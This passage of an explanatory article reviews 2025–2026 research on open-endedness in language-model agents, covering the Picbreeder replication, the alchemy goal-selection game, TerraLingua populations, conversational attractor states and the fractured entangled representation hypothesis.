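2. It breeds pictures as Picbreeder's visitors did, choosing parents from 15 pictures at a time.
3. After 20 generations, it publishes one picture with a title.

Separate copies of the model rate the published pictures from 1 to 5, and the ratings affect what later agents see. Each run produced 2,000 pictures, one per session. Earle and colleagues repeated each experiment six times and used Gemini 2.5 Pro for the main runs.

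The agents had no target picture, but their instructions gave them a loose goal, to "evolve images that resemble familiar real-world objects", whereas Picbreeder's visitors could pursue whatever they found interesting. The agents also had less freedom over when to stop. In early trials without a fixed session length, they quickly published one minor variation after another.

Earle and colleagues compared the archives on four measures:

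- Semantic recall is how closely the archive's best match resembles each of 1,824 common objects.
- Visual coverage is how widely the pictures differ. A program picks 100 pictures that are as far apart as possible in an embedding space, then finds how large a circle around each would have to be for the circles to include every picture. Near-copies don't increase the score.
- Semantic coverage is the same calculation for one-sentence captions, which Gemini 2.5 Pro writes.
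- Tree balance is how evenly the family tree branches. It is low if most pictures descend from a few favorites.

| Archive | Semantic recall | Visual coverage | Semantic coverage | Tree balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human users | 0.089 | 0.681 | 0.730 | 0.363 |
| Models, default | 0.087 | 0.614 | 0.696 | 0.235 |
| Models, 25% random choices | 0.088 | 0.638 | 0.717 | 0.249 |
| Models, 100 personas | 0.089 | 0.659 | 0.710 | 0.473 |
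| Models, 1,000 personas | 0.088 | 0.665 | 0.734 | 0.476 |
| Entirely random choices | 0.080 | 0.612 | 0.692 | 0.540 |

In the default run, the models scored close to people on recall, the measure that best matches their instructions. They did no better than random choices on either kind of coverage. Their choices evidently made the pictures more recognizable without making the collection more varied.

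The low tree balance suggests why. The agents kept returning to the same parents, and their archives contained dozens of slight variations on a fox or a fishbone. Earle and colleagues also traced the ancestry of two similar cars. The human car descended from a face, an eye and a frog, and the models' car descended from an abstract bird, a car seat, a dashboard and a hood ornament. According to Sakana AI's *The AI Picbreeder Experiment* (2026), the agents often notice interesting patterns but are "more likely to become trapped in them".

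### Random choices, memory and personas

Replacing a quarter of the agents' selections with random ones made the archive more varied without lowering recall. More randomness than that made the pictures less recognizable. The family tree changed little, because the agents still decided which archived picture to start from and kept choosing their favorites.

Memory affected visual coverage unevenly. Agents that saw only the current 15 pictures often published duplicates, and their coverage was 0.527. Showing them one previous step, as in the default run, raised it to 0.614, but showing them ten lowered it to 0.512. Several of the ten-step runs filled up with nearly photorealistic soda cans seen from above. Earle and colleagues suspect that a long record of its own choices reinforces whatever an agent has already decided to make. Agents that saw the whole session scored higher than those shown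 ten steps, at 0.595, but they were also told not to publish anything redundant, so the difference may not be due to memory.

The largest gains came from personas. A language model wrote 1,000 personality traits, such as acting like a bored teenager or preferring images that evoke campfire smoke, and each session began with one drawn at random. With ten personas, each agent could find pictures in the archive that matched its persona and keep refining them. One agent looking for terracotta red produced many almost identical red squares. With 1,000, an agent usually had to start from a picture that matched a different persona, which may be why the archive became more varied.

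With 1,000 personas, semantic coverage reached 0.734, slightly above the human 0.730. Yet 10% to 20% of the pictures in the many-persona archives (200 to 400 in an archive of 2,000) were dense, mostly gray patterns that depict nothing recognizable. Semantic coverage depends on only about a hundred widely separated captions, so there are enough of these patterns to determine the score by themselves if the captioning model describes each one differently. Earle and colleagues compare them to adversarial images, which cause a model to detect things that people don't see. They propose captioning each picture several times to check whether the descriptions agree.

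A high score on any one of the other measures is also weak evidence that an archive is as interesting as the human one. Entirely random choices gave the highest tree balance, and their semantic coverage was only 5% below the human figure. Earle and colleagues rely partly on their own impression that the human pictures are more evocative, and suggest asking people to judge the archives in a controlled study.

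The newer Gemini 3 Pro did worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro and kept returning to mushrooms, while two smaller Qwen models produced little but noise. The researchers tested random choices, memory and personas separately, so combining them might bring the results closer to the human archive. Growing an archive to the size of the human one, with full memory, costs about $10,000.

### Choosing which potion to learn

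In Picbreeder, a model's choice of goal is hard to distinguish from its ability to reach it. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) separates the two with an alchemy game. On each turn, a player chooses one of six potions and guesses its recipe, two or four ingredients in a particular order. The game reveals whether the guess was right. After a short practice, players have 144 turns of free choice, followed by a surprise test on all six potions. The researchers compared 175 people, who received no reward for learning the recipes, with five models that each played 50 games.

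| Player | Turns that repeat the last potion | Correct guesses during free choice | Correct guesses on the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 54% | 40% | 64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53% | 70% | 99% |
| GPT-5 | 93% | 87% | 22% |
| Qwen3 32B | 94% | 68% | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93% | 7% | 16% |
| Centaur | 35% | 26% | 17% |

GPT-5 typically found one easy recipe and used it for the rest of the game, so it succeeded far more often than people did but learned much less. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was just as repetitive, choosing the first potion on the list most often in every game, but it rarely found that potion's recipe. Centaur, a model trained on the results of psychology experiments, switched potions more than people did but learned little.

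Molinaro and colleagues also measured how widely players spread their choices, using the entropy −Σ *p* · ln *p*, where *p* is the share of turns spent on each potion. People averaged 1.67, equivalent to dividing their turns equally among 5.3 potions. GPT-5 averaged 0.12, equivalent to 1.1 potions. Prompting GPT-5 to reason step by step lowered its average to 0.04, and telling it to act like the students in the original experiment lowered it to 0.08. Replacing the potions with acrobatic moves or invented words left the main conclusions unchanged.

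Nobody had told the players to learn all the recipes, so GPT-5's strategy makes sense if the aim is to succeed as often as possible. The study measures whether a player tries to learn when nobody requires it, which is narrower than intelligence. Most people tried, unlike most of the models. Gemini 2.5 Pro was a clear exception, which is evidence against the claim that language models in general can't do this. But its 50 games varied less than the people's games did, and a group of explorers needs variety. Systems such as OMNI-EPIC use a model to choose tasks on the assumption that it has absorbed human interests, and these results suggest that developers should first check whether that holds for the particular model.

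### Populations with nothing to do but survive

Even if single agents repeat themselves, a population might keep changing because its members die and leave things behind. *TerraLingua* (2026) describes a world in which 20 agents, all running the same 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, start on a 50-by-50 grid. They need food, live for at most 100 steps and can reproduce. They can also leave notes on the grid, which other agents can read, change or destroy. The researchers ran each of eight conditions five times, for up to 3,000 steps per run.

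When the instructions gave only the physical rules, on average populations lasted 1,590 steps and agents wrote 2.3 notes each. With a little general guidance, agents wrote 5.3 notes each and populations survived about as long. When the instructions asked for creativity and innovation, agents wrote 9.6 notes each but neglected to eat and reproduce, and their populations died out after 108 steps. Like any other objective, a request for creativity can evidently lead agents to neglect everything else.

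The notes were mostly greetings, food reports and plans for working together. In one run, though, notes about first meetings led to a formal protocol for sharing energy, and in another, orders to report to a command hub provoked a series of manifestos for independence. A language model scored each note's novelty from 0 to 5. Most got zero, and only 0.4% of those written with minimal guidance scored above 3. Even a high score could mean little, because the model compared each note only with earlier ones in the same run, so "Hello, I'm alive!" scored 5 because it came first.

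The agents built on one another's work. With minimal guidance and scarce food, the longest chain of notes, each drawing on an earlier one, averaged 175 notes. With plentiful food and a longer memory, it averaged 102, and *TerraLingua* concludes that those agents rarely built systematically on earlier notes. However, their populations lasted only 419 steps, a quarter as long as the others, so their chains may have been shorter because they had less time. When agents could not see existing notes, chains stayed short and highly novel notes were rarer, although those populations survived longest.

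### Conversations that settle down

Two models can also sustain a conversation by themselves, since each reply becomes part of the other's prompt. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, had models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, with one arguing for a proposal and the other against it. They converted each reply into a list of 384 numbers and subtracted the average for its topic, so the remaining differences mostly reflected how a model talks.

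Debates between two copies of the same model began in much the same place for every model, then moved towards a region characteristic of that model. Ko and Geiping call these regions attractors. In debates between different models, Claude Haiku 4.5 drew its partners towards its own habits, such as commenting on the conversation, while GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced.

One of their statistics is weaker evidence than it appears. For each model, Ko and Geiping divide the average squared distance between its final replies and those of the nearest other model by the spread of its own final replies. They treat any result above 1 as a sign of separate regions, and the models scored between 1.50 and 4.08. But if *W*_A and *W*_B are the two models' spreads and *d* is the distance between their centers, the score equals

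1 + (*W*_B + *d*²) / *W*_A,

which can't be less than 1. Two models whose replies had the same center and spread would score 2. The repeated runs are better evidence. Conversations with different random seeds ended in similar regions, and models still separated when the researchers assigned them no sides in the debate.

Less structured conversations can end more strangely. Ko and Geiping recall Anthropic's 2025 finding that over 90% of conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4 moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude to exchanges of symbols, which Anthropic called a "spiritual bliss" attractor. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Qwen3 235B, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also reached a spiritual or symbolic phase before the halfway point of a conversation and remained in that phase. Claude Sonnet 4.5 classified the phases of all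 the conversations, including its own.

This may happen because each model returns a slightly stronger version of its partner's tone, whereas a person would normally change the subject. A tendency that grew by 20% with each reply would be about 38 times as strong after 20 replies. Under Hughes and colleagues' definition, a conversation that has settled like this is no longer open-ended, because an observer has little left to learn from it.

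### Two networks that draw the same skull

Some researchers suspect a cause inside the networks. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), including Lehman and Stanley, propose that ordinary training organizes a network's knowledge badly, even when its outputs are right. They call this the fractured entangled representation hypothesis. A representation is fractured if the network uses several separate mechanisms for what should be one concept, and entangled if things that should be independent affect one another. Budd and Scarfe use the hypothesis to argue that language models lack real creativity.

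Two simple programs for drawing a face illustrate the difference. The first measures how far each pixel is from the vertical midline and draws an eye wherever the distance is 3. The second draws one eye at position −3 and another at position 3. Both produce the same picture. But changing the 3 to a 4 in the first program moves both eyes outwards and produces a new face, while the same change in the second moves only one eye and spoils the face.

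Kumar and colleagues looked for this difference in the network behind Picbreeder's skull. They rewrote it as an equivalent network with regular layers, copied the layout, and gave the copy random weights. Then they trained the copy with gradient descent, which adjusts weights step by step to reduce error, until it drew practically the same skull. Each unit's activity in these networks depends only on a pixel's position, so it can be drawn as a picture. In the bred network, symmetrical patterns appear in the early layers, and the skull is built from only 24 distinct patterns. In the trained copy, the patterns are irregular, and symmetry appears only in the final output.

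The researchers then varied one weight at a time. In the bred network, one weight opens and closes the mouth and another makes an eye wink, while the picture remains a skull. In the trained network, changing a weight usually distorts the skull in a way that has no obvious meaning. The paper shows selected examples, but the researchers published the full set. They found the same contrast in two other Picbreeder images.

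They suggest that the order of learning made the difference. The skull's ancestors were first symmetrical, then looked like faces, then like skulls, so each new feature could build on the earlier ones. Gradient descent optimized directly for the finished picture. The choice of algorithm probably isn't the whole explanation, because Woolley and Stanley got needlessly complex networks when they gave Picbreeder's own algorithm a fixed target.

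A skull that models bred without human help in the Picbreeder replication provides a further test. When Earle and colleagues varied the weights of the network that draws it, the skull changed smoothly and mostly still looked like a skull, but no single weight neatly controlled a feature such as the mouth. This network falls between the other two. The result is encouraging for automated breeding, but the starting pictures differed, and the comparison still doesn't separate the effect of the search from that of the algorithm.

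### From skulls to language models

The hypothesis matters for creativity because a new variation usually has to preserve most of the old regularities. A designer who understands that butterflies are symmetrical can invent a plausible new wing pattern, while one who has memorized the two wings separately will probably draw wings that don't match.

The evidence from large models is much thinner. Kumar and colleagues report that GPT-3 correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three attempts, but gave 10 as the total of 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese every time. In 2025, GPT-4o could draw a man with an extra thumb but not an ape with one. These failures could reflect a fractured concept of counting or of thumbs, but they could also have a simpler explanation, that the training data contained fewer examples of the cases the models got wrong.

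GPT-4 no longer made the error with geese. Kumar and colleagues reply that a model can cover a subject completely and still be fractured underneath, as the skull network is. That is true, but it means correct answers can't count against the hypothesis, so researchers have to look inside the models. Some have, and Kumar and colleagues cite a network trained on the board game Othello that tracked the board with many narrow rules. Still, a language model learns from trillions of words and has to use the same concepts in many contexts, whereas the skull network learned one picture. Kumar and colleagues accept that enough data might force a network to unify its concepts, and they suggest training one network on two skulls, then four, and eventually trillions.

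### Can gradient descent do better?

Two later studies weaken the idea that a well-organized network requires open-ended search. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) kept the sparse wiring of Picbreeder networks and retrained the remaining weights with gradient descent. Some of the resulting networks had partly symmetrical internal patterns. The researchers also developed a method that repeatedly removes units that duplicate the activity of others in the same layer, which cut one network from 5,477 weights to 343.

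Do and colleagues scored each network by the share of its weights that could change while a vision-language model still recognized the picture. Networks pruned by their method scored above zero, while networks of the same size pruned by three standard methods scored exactly zero. Using a few more or fewer layers could eliminate most of the benefit. Gradient descent never recovered the clean organization of the Picbreeder originals. They tested only small, simple networks and no transformers, the type behind language models.

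The other study comes from Stanley's team at Lila Sciences. Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, add a second network that tries to compress the activity patterns of the first. The main network then learns to minimize

task error + λ · compression error,

where λ sets how much the second part counts. A symmetrical pattern is easier to compress than an irregular patchwork, so the main network has a reason to become more orderly. When it learned to draw Picbreeder's butterfly, its internal patterns were visibly more regular than those of an ordinary network.

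The researchers also tried the method on a small transformer that had to learn division in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around after 96. In an ordinary run, the transformer fitted its training examples within 1,000 steps but took about 79,000 to solve problems it had not seen. The second network reduced the typical number of steps by a factor of about 12. Computation fell by a smaller factor, because each step also involves running the second network, and often training it. This is still good evidence that better-organized representations, or at least the pressure towards them, can help a network find a general rule. Sheppard and colleagues conclude that a suitable training penalty might achieve what had seemed to require open-ended search.

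Neither study tests whether fractured representations make models repetitive. In the Picbreeder replication, adding personas to the prompt increased variety without changing the model's weights, so some of the repetition must come from how people use the model. In the alchemy game, however, rewording the prompt hardly helped GPT-5, which makes a cause inside the model more plausible.

The hypothesis also predicts that models will be clumsy at the edges of human knowledge, where training data is scarce. The mathematical proofs of autumn 2026 are hard to reconcile with a strong version of that prediction, though a defender could point to the enormous computation behind them. A more direct test would be to train two language models on the same text, only one with a penalty like Sheppard and colleagues', and have both breed pictures.
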